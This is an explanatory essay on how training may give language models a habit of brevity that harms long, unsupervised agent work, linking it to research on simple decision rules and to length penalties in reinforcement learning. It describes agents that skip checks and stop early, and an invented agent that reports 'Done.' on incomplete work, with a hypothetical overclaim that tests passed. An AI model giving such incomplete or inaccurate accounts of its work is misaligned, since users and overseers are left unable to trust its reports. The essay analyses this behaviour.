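# Learned brevity habits in language models and why they fail in long agent tasks

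## What is a learned brevity habit, and how can it harm an agent's work?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long pieces of work unsupervised. Some also tend to answer in few words, reason briefly or finish early. A *brevity heuristic* is a learned tendency to use fewer words, reasoning steps or actions without weighing what would be lost in the case at hand. Skipping a pointless check is sensible, but a model that skips checks whether or not they are pointless has a brevity heuristic.

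A learned brevity habit may do little harm in a short exchange with a person who reads every answer, but it could do much more when a model works alone for hours and has to catch its own mistakes. The reasons for this concern lie in how developers make these models and what changes when a model starts to act as well as talk.

### How developers train a chat model

Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and they write by predicting the next token. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of `const x = await`, after which a well-trained model assigns a high probability to `fetch` and almost none to `banana`. The model adds one token to the text and then runs the whole computation again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes. This loop accounts for most of the user's waiting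 time and most of the cost of output, which gives both developers and customers a reason to like short output.

A language model is first trained to predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully.

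*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind an early instruction-following model, describes three training steps. The model first imitates example answers that people wrote. A separate reward model then learns from people's comparisons which answers they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The raters judged answers they had in front of them and could read, which is relevant to learned brevity habits.

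More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify, such as mathematics and coding. The model attempts a task, the program scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers can also add other terms to the score, such as a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer outputs or attempts. This general kind of training also produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

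A model's weights stay fixed after training. A user's instructions can steer the model but do not change its weights, so the model brings the habits it learned in training to every task, including tasks they do not suit.

### From chat model to agent

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools let the model search and edit files, run programs or browse the web, and the model sees the result of each action before it produces the next. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and can end a run. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes it as a scaffold that manages context, prompts, state and control flow. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the agent's last action.

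Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, lists six steps the agent might take when told to "fix the failing tests". It runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. The last step is a check, which is an action or piece of reasoning meant to find out whether work already done is correct or complete. A bare agent loop doesn't guarantee this check. An agent's stopping rule is the condition under which it ends its search, checking or work. In the simplest arrangement in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more information. A harness can impose a stricter rule, such as a script that prevents the agent from finishing until the tests pass.

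Agents also run into a limit that short chats seldom reach. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and an agent's record of instructions, files and program output fills that window quickly. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that a single debugging session can use tens of thousands of tokens, and that performance falls as the window fills. Near the limit, the harness usually performs compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the record with a shorter version so that the agent can continue. Compaction may remove detailed instructions from early in the session, or details that seemed disposable but turn out to matter later.

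It can be hard to tell whether an agent skipped work because of a learned brevity habit. Suppose a user asks at the start for a full test run, and three hours later the agent finishes without one. The agent may have followed a brevity heuristic, or it may equally have lost the instruction.

### Three things that can be short

Anthropic sorts the tokens that a working agent produces into thinking, tool calls and text for the user. A model can shorten any one of these without shortening the others, and the consequences differ. People often speak of "brevity" as one thing, perhaps partly because all three kinds of output come from the same loop and cost the same per token.

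The companies' own controls show that the length of a reply is separate from the amount of work behind it. OpenAI offers developers one setting for how detailed the answer is and another for how much the model reasons before answering. Anthropic has a setting called effort, which governs how much work the model does on a request. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* says that the setting "barely changes" the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies. But lower effort generally means fewer tool calls. Anthropic also warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, is more likely to skip searches and checks, or to finish too soon, when it works from a long agent prompt at the lowest setting. The final message can therefore look much the same even when the model has done less work.

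Anthropic lists terse confirmation messages among the general tendencies of low effort, so shorter messages and fewer actions can occur together. But fewer actions don't always mean less work, because at low effort a model also tends to combine several operations into one tool call. For example, a single command that edits forty files does as much editing as forty separate commands. The hypothesis depends on whether the agent dropped any checks, which can't be determined from the length of its final message or the number of its actions.

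OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* also discusses writing style and task completion separately. Under writing style, it says that GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default than its predecessors, and suggests that developers revisit old instructions such as "be concise". Under task completion, it advises developers to ask the model to check that it has finished the work, and says that higher reasoning effort can help the model persist through the final checks.

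Much confusion comes from treating short messages, short reasoning and skipped work as the same thing. A new model's curt messages don't show whether it runs the tests. Finding that a model solves school mathematics just as well with half the reasoning is little evidence about a four-hour job in which the model needed a second search and didn't run it.

### An invented example: one date format, 60 files

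Suppose a company's software writes dates the American way, month first, and the company wants the day first. Sixty files contain code that writes or reads dates, and an agent working alone has to change them all. It searches once for the usual format code, `%m/%d/%Y`, and finds 47 files. It edits those correctly, runs no tests, and reports "Done." The search missed the other 13 files because some join the month, day and year by hand and others take the format from a settings file.

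On 3 April, a changed file writes the date as 03/04/2026, and an unchanged file reads it as 4 March without raising an error. The two readings agree on 4 April, but other dates are misread until the 13th, when an unchanged file reads 13 as the month and the program stops with an error. By then there may be several days of wrongly dated invoices, and somebody has to work out which ones they are.

The damage came directly from the actions the agent skipped. A second search could have found some of the 13 files it missed, and a test that used a date like 25 December would have failed at once. A little more reasoning might also have helped, if it had raised the question of how else a program can write a date. A longer report alone would not have helped, because four paragraphs about the 47 edits would have left the same 13 files untouched. If the agent had done all this work, its one-word report,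 "Done.", would have been correct.

Still, the report is somewhat flawed, because the agent could have shown the user where to look in nine words: "Edited 47 files from one search; ran no tests." If the agent had written that all tests passed, that would have been an overclaim, a report of work that its own record shows it did not do.

The same habit does less harm in a chat. Suppose somebody asks how to print today's date in Python with the day first, and the model replies with one unchecked line of code that puts the month first. The person runs it on 5 December, sees 12/05 instead of 05/12, and asks again. This takes perhaps half a minute. The model didn't check its work in either case, but in the chat the person checked it with little effort, because there was only one line to try and a reason to try it immediately. Anthropic advises users that Claude "stops when the work looks done",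 and that without a check the agent can run, "every mistake waits for you to notice it." That wait is a few seconds in the chat, but lasts until the 13th in the office with the 60 files.

Mistakes in a chat are not always easy to notice. A wrong filing deadline, for example, looks as plausible as the right one. Quick, visible feedback protected against this in the Python case, and an agent with a good set of tests can get the same kind of feedback if it runs them.

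Real agents do fail in this way. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) tested agents on large refactorings, which are meant to restructure code without changing its behaviour. On changes of up to roughly five files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 edited about as many files as the reference solutions. On larger changes they edited fewer. 90% of the reference solutions stayed within about 20 files, while 90% of the agents' attempts stayed within about 10. The agents often edited the core files but stopped before updating the configuration, the documentation, the test data and the outlying code that used what they had changed.

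That is weaker evidence for a brevity habit than its close resemblance to the invented agent suggests. The same analysis found agents repeatedly reading files, trying edits, failing tests and reverting, which used up many rounds without reaching new files. Their work was incomplete, but not because they were saving effort. The date example may also make the hypothesis look slightly stronger than it is, because parts of a date change can be made with mechanical bulk edits. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), even the best model missed necessary places in a meaningful share of refactorings, but scores rose slightly among the very largest tasks, many of which were mass renamings that an agent can do this way.

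*SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) asked agents to move whole software projects to a different technology. Among 340 runs in which the agent actually carried out the move, 58% passed at least 99% of a fixed set of checks on the program's behaviour, but only 26% passed all of them. A project that passes 99% of the checks looks done, so an agent that stops when its work looks done has little reason to continue. These figures don't show whether the agents could have fixed the remaining failures if they had carried on.

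### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis that brevity habits harm long agent work bundles together three claims:

1. The habit is learned. Training gave the model a tendency to spend little, and the tendency is more than chance or a lack of ability.
2. The habit fitted the setting where the model learned it. There, the saving cost little, or people actually preferred the result.
3. The change of setting causes the harm. The same habit now operates where errors cost more, or where nobody sees them soon, and this accounts for the losses.

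Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true without the others. For example, a model might have learned to be brief from a length penalty, and brevity might have been sensible in chat, but agents built on the model might fail at long tasks only because the tasks are too hard for them.

A natural way to test whether the habit is learned is to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the reward favours brevity, then compare how they behave. Developers can almost certainly train a model to use fewer tokens. Anthropic states that its models learned how to behave at each effort level during training, and that this behaviour is stored in the fixed weights. But users set the effort level deliberately, so this doesn't show that a model saves tokens blindly when nobody has asked it to. A comparison in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* provides somewhat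 closer evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window, but Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this in the same harness. The tendency must therefore have depended at least partly on the model, although the comparison can't show which part of training produced it.

The claim that the brevity habit suits short exchanges rests on ecological rationality, the view that a decision rule should be judged by how well it suits the environment where someone uses it. Supporting the claim takes evidence that brief answers in short exchanges were about as accurate as longer ones and that users were better off with them. People in a hurry may instead have failed to notice what the short answers left out. In that case, the habit was a defect from the start, and developers should remove it everywhere, not only from agents.

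Claim 3 is about mismatch, a loss that arises because a rule that worked well where it was learned is now applied where the consequences, cues or feedback are different. Researchers can test it by keeping the model and task the same while changing the setting, or by making an agent check more and seeing whether fewer errors remain. In the date example, whether skipping the extra checks did harm depends on what they would have found. If the agent would only have searched for the same format code again, or would have misread the failing test, it lost nothing by skipping those steps. Extra checking can even do harm. Anthropic's signs of too much effort include a model that reaches a correct answer, keeps verifying it, and talks itself out of it.

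## When does a simple rule suit its environment?

Doing less can sometimes improve an answer as well as save effort. Psychologists have studied when this happens for several decades, and much of their work goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Simon thought that people seldom find the best option because they lack the time, knowledge and computing power to compare them all. Instead they *satisfice* by setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that meets it. For example, someone who wants a two-bedroom flat within half an hour of work is satisficing if they sign for the first one that qualifies.

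Simon thought that the environment, as well as the limits of the mind, helped explain behaviour. In a 1956 article he emphasised how minds fit the environments they live in, and in 1990 he compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are "the structure of task environments and the computational capabilities of the actor". Examining one blade isn't enough to tell how well the scissors cut. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, quoted Simon's comparison and complained that theories of human inference had focused almost entirely on the mind.

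Ecological rationality grew out of that complaint. Its researchers study which environments a given rule succeeds or fails in, and why. Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer's *Ecological Rationality* (2012) is a book on the subject. On this view, whether it is good to stop early depends on the environment, for a person and presumably for a program.

### How take-the-best works

The best-known rule in this research is *take-the-best*, a way to guess which of two things scores higher on some measure. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it by guessing which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They used all 83 cities with more than 100,000 people, and nine yes-or-no facts, called *cues*, about each city, such as whether it has a major-league soccer team. A cue's validity is how often it gives the right answer in pairs where it is true of only one city. The soccer cue has a validity of 0.87 because,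 when only one city has a major-league team, that city is the larger one in 87% of pairs.

A person who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one. Otherwise, take-the-best has three parts:

- Search rule: look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
- Stopping rule: stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
- Decision rule: choose the city that has it.

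These are the six most valid cues for four of the cities:

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Bremen | Essen | Dortmund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Major-league soccer team | 0.87 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | yes | no | no |
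| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | no | no | yes | no |

For Hamburg and Bremen, the search passes over the first row, stops at the second and correctly picks Hamburg, which had 1.65 million people to Bremen's 0.55 million. The two cities have the same value on all eight other cues, so reading further would not have helped.

For Essen and Dortmund, the search stops at the soccer-team cue and picks Dortmund. That is wrong, because Essen had about 627,000 people and Dortmund 599,000. The licence-plate cue, three rows further down, favours Essen. But someone who looked up all nine cues and weighted each by its validity would have made the same mistake, because the cities differ only on these two cues and the soccer cue has the higher validity.

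Gigerenzer and Goldstein then ran a competition on all 3,403 pairs of cities, with simulated people who knew different amounts about them. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time on average. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the best weights for combining all the cues, was right 65.7% of the time. But take-the-best needed only 5.9 of a possible 20 pieces of information per decision on average.

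The comparison slightly favors take-the-best because the simulated people were given the order of the cues. In *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell (2008) report the objection that a simple rule may need vast earlier computation to order its cues. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's results partly answer this objection. A variant that looked up cues in random order was still right 64.7% of the time, although it fell about four percentage points behind when people knew everything about every city. Even this variant requires knowing whether each cue counts for or against a city. A language model's training is earlier computation of this kind, and it is part of the reason a trained model can give a quick answer with little further computation.

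### Why ignoring information can reduce error

Matching a complex method with less effort is a good result, but researchers in this tradition claim that a simple rule can be more accurate. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews 20 comparisons on subjects that range from biology to economics. On average, take-the-best predicted more accurately than regression, using 2.4 cues per decision compared with 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton call this a *less-is-more effect*, meaning that more information or computation helps up to a point and then makes the answer worse, even if it takes no extra effort.

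The regression was better at matching data it had already seen and worse at predicting new cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this with a standard formula from statistics:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose many people each draw a different small sample from the same world and apply the same method to it. Bias is the distance between their average answer and the truth. Variance measures how much their answers differ from one another, and noise is the variation that no method can predict. A crude method might be 2 degrees too low on average, with a variance of 1. Leaving noise aside, its mean squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. A flexible method might have no bias but a variance of 9, which gives an error of 9. If ten times as much data cut both variances to a tenth, the crude method's error would be 4.1 and the flexible method's 0.9.

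Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with temperatures. They set a place's true yearly pattern as a cubic curve, took 30 noisy readings from it, and fitted polynomials of different degrees. The degree-2 polynomial predicted better than the degree-10 one, even though only the degree-10 polynomial can reproduce a cubic exactly, because the degree-10 polynomial also fitted the noise.

Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring relations between cues, which are hard to estimate from a few examples. When researchers changed only the search rule so that it took those relations into account, accuracy on the city problem fell to about the level of more complex methods. But in one artificial environment with unrelated cues, take-the-best had no bias and was still less accurate than the modified version.

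Researchers have disputed how far the advantage extends. Nick Chater and colleagues found in 2003 that neural networks and other complex methods did better than take-the-best once they could learn from more than about 40% of the cities. Brighton later pointed out that their test included the cities the methods had learned from, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best did better at every sample size.

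This explanation covers only some of what an agent might skip. Take-the-best gains accuracy because it avoids estimating things from scarce and noisy data. In the example of the 60 files, testing the date 25 December involves no such estimate, because the program either reads the date correctly or doesn't. Skipping the test saves money but can't reduce variance. By contrast, when a model rechecks its answer only by rereading it, its second opinion is a noisy cue that could make the final answer worse. Less-is-more effects therefore give some support to short deliberation, but much less to skipping a reliable test.

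### What makes an environment suit a simple rule

The most obvious feature is how hard it is to get cues. A red deer stag that wants to take over a rival's harem first compares roars, then walks alongside the rival, and fights only if neither has settled the matter. Roars are the easiest cue to get, because the stag can hear a rival in a forest before seeing him. The fight is the most informative cue, but it comes last because it requires close contact. When cues are easy to get and nobody knows which ones to trust, Gigerenzer and Brighton recommend a more cautious rule of stopping only when two cues point the same way. An agent in an unfamiliar code base, with tests that run in seconds, seems to be in this situation.

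Stopping early also works better when cues are redundant, because a second cue adds little if it mostly agrees with the first. In the 60-file example, a second search for the same format code would have been redundant, unlike a search for hand-assembled dates. Redundancy can't fully explain why take-the-best works, though, because it also did well on the city cues, which overlapped only slightly.

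Unequal weights matter because they can make the first cue decisive. If four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other three together, so they cannot reverse the decision. Researchers call such an environment *noncompensatory*. In a *compensatory* environment, with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1 for example, the second and third cues can together overturn the first, so someone who stops after one cue will sometimes choose wrongly.

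People also need feedback to find out which rule works, and they may need a lot of it. In one experiment that Gigerenzer and Brighton criticise, participants had 60 trials to learn the order of four cues, the last two of which had validities of 0.70 and 0.69. Even someone with a perfect memory would have needed at least 100 trials to tell those two apart. Slow feedback makes learning harder, and misleading feedback can teach the wrong rule. If a grader gives full marks to work that only looks complete, the learner sees no penalty for leaving something out.

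The last feature is how much harm an error does. The city competition counts every wrong answer equally, so it provides little evidence about this, and some of an agent's mistakes can be far more harmful than others. A simple rule can still be suitable when the stakes are high. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe a procedure that sorts heart attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions, and it was more accurate than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables. But those questions had been shown to work on real patients, while an agent that stops when its work looks done may have no comparable evidence that its rule works for the task in front of it.

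Satisficing suits an environment where the options disappear quickly, as potential mates do near the end of a breeding season. The agent's task was different because the 13 files it missed would have stayed available.

### What people do when the environment changes

A rule can suit the setting where someone learned it and fail in another. Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration in 1942. He gave people three jars of known sizes and asked them to measure out a certain amount of water. One formula solved a series of problems: fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. Later problems also had a shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the formula works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling the first jar and pouring off 3 units (23 − 3 = 20). Many people who had practised the formula kept using it.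 Their habit made them take more steps than they needed, so this kind of persistence isn't limited to habits of brevity.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein built a similar habit into a rule called *take-the-last*, which starts with whichever cue settled the previous question. In an early run of their competition, it beat every other method by about ten percentage points. They then noticed that they had presented the cities in a fixed order, pairing the largest with each of the others in turn, so a cue that had just worked was likely to work again. After they shuffled the pairs, take-the-last lost its lead and finished slightly behind take-the-best.

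Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed a theory of how people learn which strategy pays. Each strategy has a score, and the chance that a person uses it equals its share of the total:

chance of using strategy *i* = score of *i* ÷ sum of all the scores

Each decision adds its payoff to the score of the strategy the person used. Suppose one strategy starts with a score of 15 and another with 3, and each correct answer earns 1. The second strategy needs 12 successes to catch up even if the first earns nothing more, and at the start the person tries it only one time in six. A strong preference is therefore slow to change, because the person rarely sees how well the alternative works. In one of the experiments, which Gigerenzer (2008) charts in slides, people had 168 trials with feedback in two environments. They came to favour take-the-best where the cues had very unequal weights.

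People don't find the right strategy at once, even when the costs are obvious. Ben Newell and colleagues paid people 7 pence for each correct guess about which of two shares would do better, and charged them 1 penny for each cue they bought, up to six. Somebody who bought all six could earn at most 1 penny per question, while guessing at random would earn 3.5 pence on average. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, reanalysed the data and found that people started with a slight preference for weighing all the evidence. By the end of 180 trials, 11 of the 24 participants had most likely settled on take-the-best and 9 on weighing the evidence. In a companion experiment, 38% kept paying for a worthless cue.

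Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer's 2006 experiment is closest to the situation of a model that moves from chat to agent work. They asked people to choose among three shares, each described by four cues, and each piece of information that a person bought cut the eventual gain by 4%. For some participants take-the-best paid better, and for others it paid to weigh all the cues. After 80 choices, half of the participants moved to the opposite environment without any change in the look of the task, and half of those got a hint that something had changed. Rieskamp's reanalysis of the 120 participants gives these results for the second 80 choices:

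| What paid in the first half | What paid in the second half | Participants using the better strategy in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Take-the-best | 77% |
| Weighing all cues | Weighing all cues | 70% |
| Take-the-best | Weighing all cues | 27% |
| Weighing all cues | Take-the-best | 65% |

People who had learned to be frugal mostly stayed frugal after it stopped being the better strategy, while people who had learned to be thorough seem to have adapted much better. This difference, which would support the brevity hypothesis, depends on how participants are classified. Bröder and Schiffer originally allowed for more kinds of thorough strategy and found no switch to take-the-best after the change. Bröder and Newell conclude that thorough strategies were somewhat more likely than take-the-best to persist when they shouldn't. The evidence that people keep their routines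 therefore looks solid, but not the evidence that frugal routines are especially persistent. Bröder and Newell add that the hint helped only marginally.

Rieskamp estimated that, under the learning theory, people moving from the frugal to the thorough environment would need about 100 more trials before they were more likely to choose the better strategy. People actually adapted faster. Adding gradual forgetting to the theory made it fit average behaviour better, but the version without forgetting still fit 90 of the 120 individuals better after Rieskamp adjusted for the extra complexity.

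People may not switch between strategies at all. They may always collect evidence until it passes some threshold, and change only the threshold. They would then look like users of take-the-best when the threshold is low and look thorough when it is high. Bröder and Newell say that existing data can't settle the question, and Marewski, Bröder and Glöckner (2018), in *Some Metatheoretical Reflections on Adaptive Decision Making and the Strategy Selection Problem*, describe the repertoire of strategies as an assumption of many frameworks. The threshold account may fit language models more naturally, since a brevity heuristic could simply be a low threshold for calling the work finished.

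### Does "fit" explain anything?

A sceptic could say that this theory is circular and that no result could count against it, because researchers judge whether a rule fitted its environment by whether the rule succeeded.

Gigerenzer and Brighton make a similar complaint about other psychologists. Some people expect black after a run of red at roulette, and some expect a basketball player who has just scored several times to score again. Researchers have used the "representativeness" heuristic to explain both beliefs, even though they are opposites. A label that can be applied to opposite results doesn't explain either of them. "Brevity heuristic" could easily become another such label if people apply it to every agent that stops early.

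The reply is to describe the environment before predicting the behaviour, as researchers have sometimes done. Whether a person has heard of a Swiss city is a good guide to its population, with a validity of 0.86, but useless for judging its distance from the town of Interlaken, with a validity of 0.51. People should therefore rely on recognition more for population than for distance. Rüdiger Pohl found that 89% of participants relied on it for population and 54% for distance. Bröder and colleagues set the payoffs in advance in 11 experimental conditions with new tasks. The more take-the-best paid relative to weighing all the cues, the more people used it, with a correlation of 0.83.

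The reply works for these experiments, but it doesn't justify every use of the word "fit". Gigerenzer and Brighton list finding a vocabulary for describing environments as one of the field's open questions. Their artificial environment met a condition known to favour take-the-best. The condition correctly implied that the rule would have no bias, but the rule still lost.

For agents, this means measuring how much effort a check takes, how reliable it is and how soon an error would surface before looking at which agents failed. The mismatch hypothesis then becomes testable. It predicts that the same degree of brevity does more damage when errors surface late than when they surface at once, and that quick feedback within an episode reduces the damage. If brief and thorough agents fail equally often on long tasks, mismatch doesn't explain the failures.

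Another objection is that a different theory explains the same thing more directly. *Resource-rational analysis*, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed, explicitly counts the resources used in thinking as a loss and looks for the strategy with the best result after subtracting that loss. If a short rule is best because further thought would lose more than it gains, the loss explains why the rule is best, and saying that the rule fits its environment adds little.

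Gigerenzer and Brighton would answer that less-is-more effects occur even when thinking takes no effort. This seems to be only a partial answer, because someone doing a resource-rational analysis can count the flexible method's worse predictions as a smaller benefit and arrive at the same rule. Rieskamp raises a harder problem for theories in which people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each strategy. People would need a strategy for the weighing, another for choosing that strategy, and so on. Newell's participants also fit badly with the idea that people work out the best strategy in advance, since they were thorough at first even though the prices clearly favoured buying little information. But people could learn the best strategy instead, and some resource-rational researchers have proposed that they learn to predict each strategy's accuracy and speed from the features of the problem.

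The two approaches are probably less opposed than their advocates suggest. Explicitly comparing the effort a test takes with the effort it is likely to save is more useful for deciding whether an agent should run one more test. Ecological rationality is more useful for asking where a habit came from and why it might persist in an environment it doesn't suit.

### From people to language models

Researchers have begun to combine ecological rationality with language models, mostly to explain human behaviour. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues had a language model write thousands of small, realistic problems, such as predicting a person's weight from their calorie intake. They then trained a separate neural network on these problems and compared its behaviour with people's behaviour in 15 earlier experiments.

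About 75% of the problems in one set involved straight-line relationships, and most of the lines sloped upwards. The network trained on this set learned rising lines more easily than falling ones (an average error of 0.53 against 0.93), as people do. Its predictions beyond the range of the examples were also closer to people's than those of a network whose training problems were based on assumptions researchers chose by hand (an error of 0.022 against 0.042).

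This is useful evidence that ordinary training can give a network a bias that matches its environment, without anyone programming in a heuristic, and it supports the general idea behind a learned brevity habit. But Jagadish and colleagues didn't test whether the language model itself had such habits, and the problems they used didn't involve stopping early or skipping checks.

The analogy between people and models is weak in several places. In Rieskamp and Otto's theory, a person has a few distinct strategies and credits each payoff to one of them. Reinforcement learning on a language model has no such set of strategies, and the behavior it strengthens can depend on the context. A model could therefore learn to be brief in chat and thorough in a code base if its training included both and rewarded them differently. Bröder and Schiffer's participants had a harder problem because the screen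 looked the same before and after the payoffs changed. A model's input usually shows whether the task is to answer a question or to work through a set of tools.

In another respect the model is worse off, because it stops learning from bad results once its weights are fixed. People in these experiments kept learning, and a hundred or so bad results could weaken a routine. The model's habit stays just as strong even if it costs users money every day. The model can still adapt within an episode to what it reads, such as a failed test, but only if it runs the test.

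The experiments also had each participant pay for the cues and receive the reward for a right answer, so people in the share experiments could discover from their own earnings that they were buying too little information. With agents, the penalty for gathering information and the harm from missing it often fall on different parties. A length penalty in training lowers the model's reward for every extra token, while the harm from a missed file falls months later on a company that had no part in the training.

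Bröder and Schiffer's hint made little difference to people who already had a routine. But developers train language models to follow instructions, so one sentence in the prompt might undo a habit that a person would need a hundred trials to lose.

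## What in training rewards a model for being brief?

A model learns a brevity habit only if something in training rewards brevity. Early evidence suggests that chat training instead rewards longer answers, even though most people prefer a short answer when it will do.

### Early chat training made answers longer

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models with 7 billion weights on three sets of preferences: people's ratings of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and computer-generated preferences about conversations. Reinforcement learning with a reward model raised the average length of answers to general questions from 100 tokens to 230, technical answers from 203 to 257, and conversational replies from 59 to 94.

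Longer answers may earn more reward because they are better, so Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, in bands of 20 tokens. On general questions, only 2% of the increase in reward remained, so the model had raised its score almost entirely by writing more. For conversations, 27% remained. For technical answers, which were already close to the length limit before this training, 53% remained.

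They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored the content of the answer:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|

The formula scores an answer only by its length. With a target of 156 tokens, any answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and any answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5. On general questions, a model trained with this formula beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as one trained with the real reward model (58%). The other two settings gave similar results. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but length doesn't fully explain the result. The winning answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons.

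The preferences favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward models amplified this bias. On general questions, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data for length, the correlation vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another fix cut the correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy, so the reward model could learn something besides length from the data.

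They also tried penalising length directly. In two of the three settings, training failed because the reward stopped improving. In the third, the penalty cut replies from 94 tokens to 72, which was still longer than the 59 tokens before training, and the judges preferred the unpenalised model.

These experiments used small models and are three years old. Even so, anyone who thinks human raters taught models to be terse would need to explain what has changed since.

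### How developers pushed back against length

Comparing answers within length bands, a form of length-controlled evaluation, stops an answer from winning because it is longer, but it doesn't favor short answers. Some newer measures do favor them. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys methods for shortening a model's reasoning and the measures researchers use to compare them. One measure divides the square of accuracy by the average number of tokens. By this measure, a model that gets 80% right with 700 tokens (0.00091) ranks above one that gets 90% right with 1,000 tokens (0.00081), despite making twice as many mistakes.

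Another measure in the survey is the fraction of tokens a model uses before it first reaches the correct answer. If a model reaches it after 300 tokens and uses another 300 to confirm it, its efficiency is 50%. The confirmation counts as waste, but only someone who already has the answer key can tell it was unnecessary. These measures are meant for comparing finished models, not training them, but a developer who optimises for them would have a reason to discourage checking.

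OpenAI's written guidance is more careful. The April 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, gives reasons for both short and long answers. OpenAI wrote that redundant text wastes the user's time and the developer's money, but that the model should also be thorough, take on laborious tasks without complaint, and produce something the user can use immediately. If asked to list every week between two dates five months apart, the model should list them all. If a file is too long for one message, it should write out the first part and offer to continue. Showing "the general pattern" and leaving the rest to the user counts as a violation.

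The October 2025 version also distinguishes live chat from output that another program will read (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user asks the model to add type labels to a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function probably has a bug, because it starts from zero and so returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. In a chat, the model should add the labels and point out the bug. If the instructions ask for only the code, it should leave the bug in place and not mention it. That is reasonable when extra text might break the program that receives the answer, but it also means the model doesn't report a problem when perhaps nobody is reading the output. The example covers only what the model reports and gives it no reason to skip looking for bugs.

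The Model Spec is stronger evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of what its training rewarded. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec leaves out the exact training recipe, and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec.

Developers can also cap the length of answers in the prompt, though such a cap isn't part of the model's training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) suggests three to six sentences or at most five bullets for a typical answer. It limits an agent's progress updates to one or two sentences and advises against narrating routine steps such as running tests. But it also tells developers to require verification of high-impact operations, such as orders and billing, and to have the agent restate any validation it did after changing something. For work on several files, the suggested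 cap allows a short paragraph and five bullets, one of them for risks, which leaves plenty of room for an agent to report that it ran no tests.

There is better evidence that users like speed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company lowered the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses, and lowered it slightly again in February after testing. It had also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, meant for users who want more thought, and took more than three weeks to restore it. A user who noticed shallower answers that January could easily have mistaken the effect of a setting for a habit of the model.

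People don't always prefer faster answers. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, expert reviewers preferred its answers to those of o3 in every category tested, although o3-pro usually took longer. Reviewers judging an answer's quality may tolerate a longer wait than ordinary users would.

### How a length penalty works

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results can reward brevity much more directly. With a length penalty, one round of training goes roughly like this:

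1. The model attempts the same task several times.
2. A program grades each attempt, for example by running tests on the code.
3. A formula lowers the reward of attempts that used too many tokens.
4. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for that task.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

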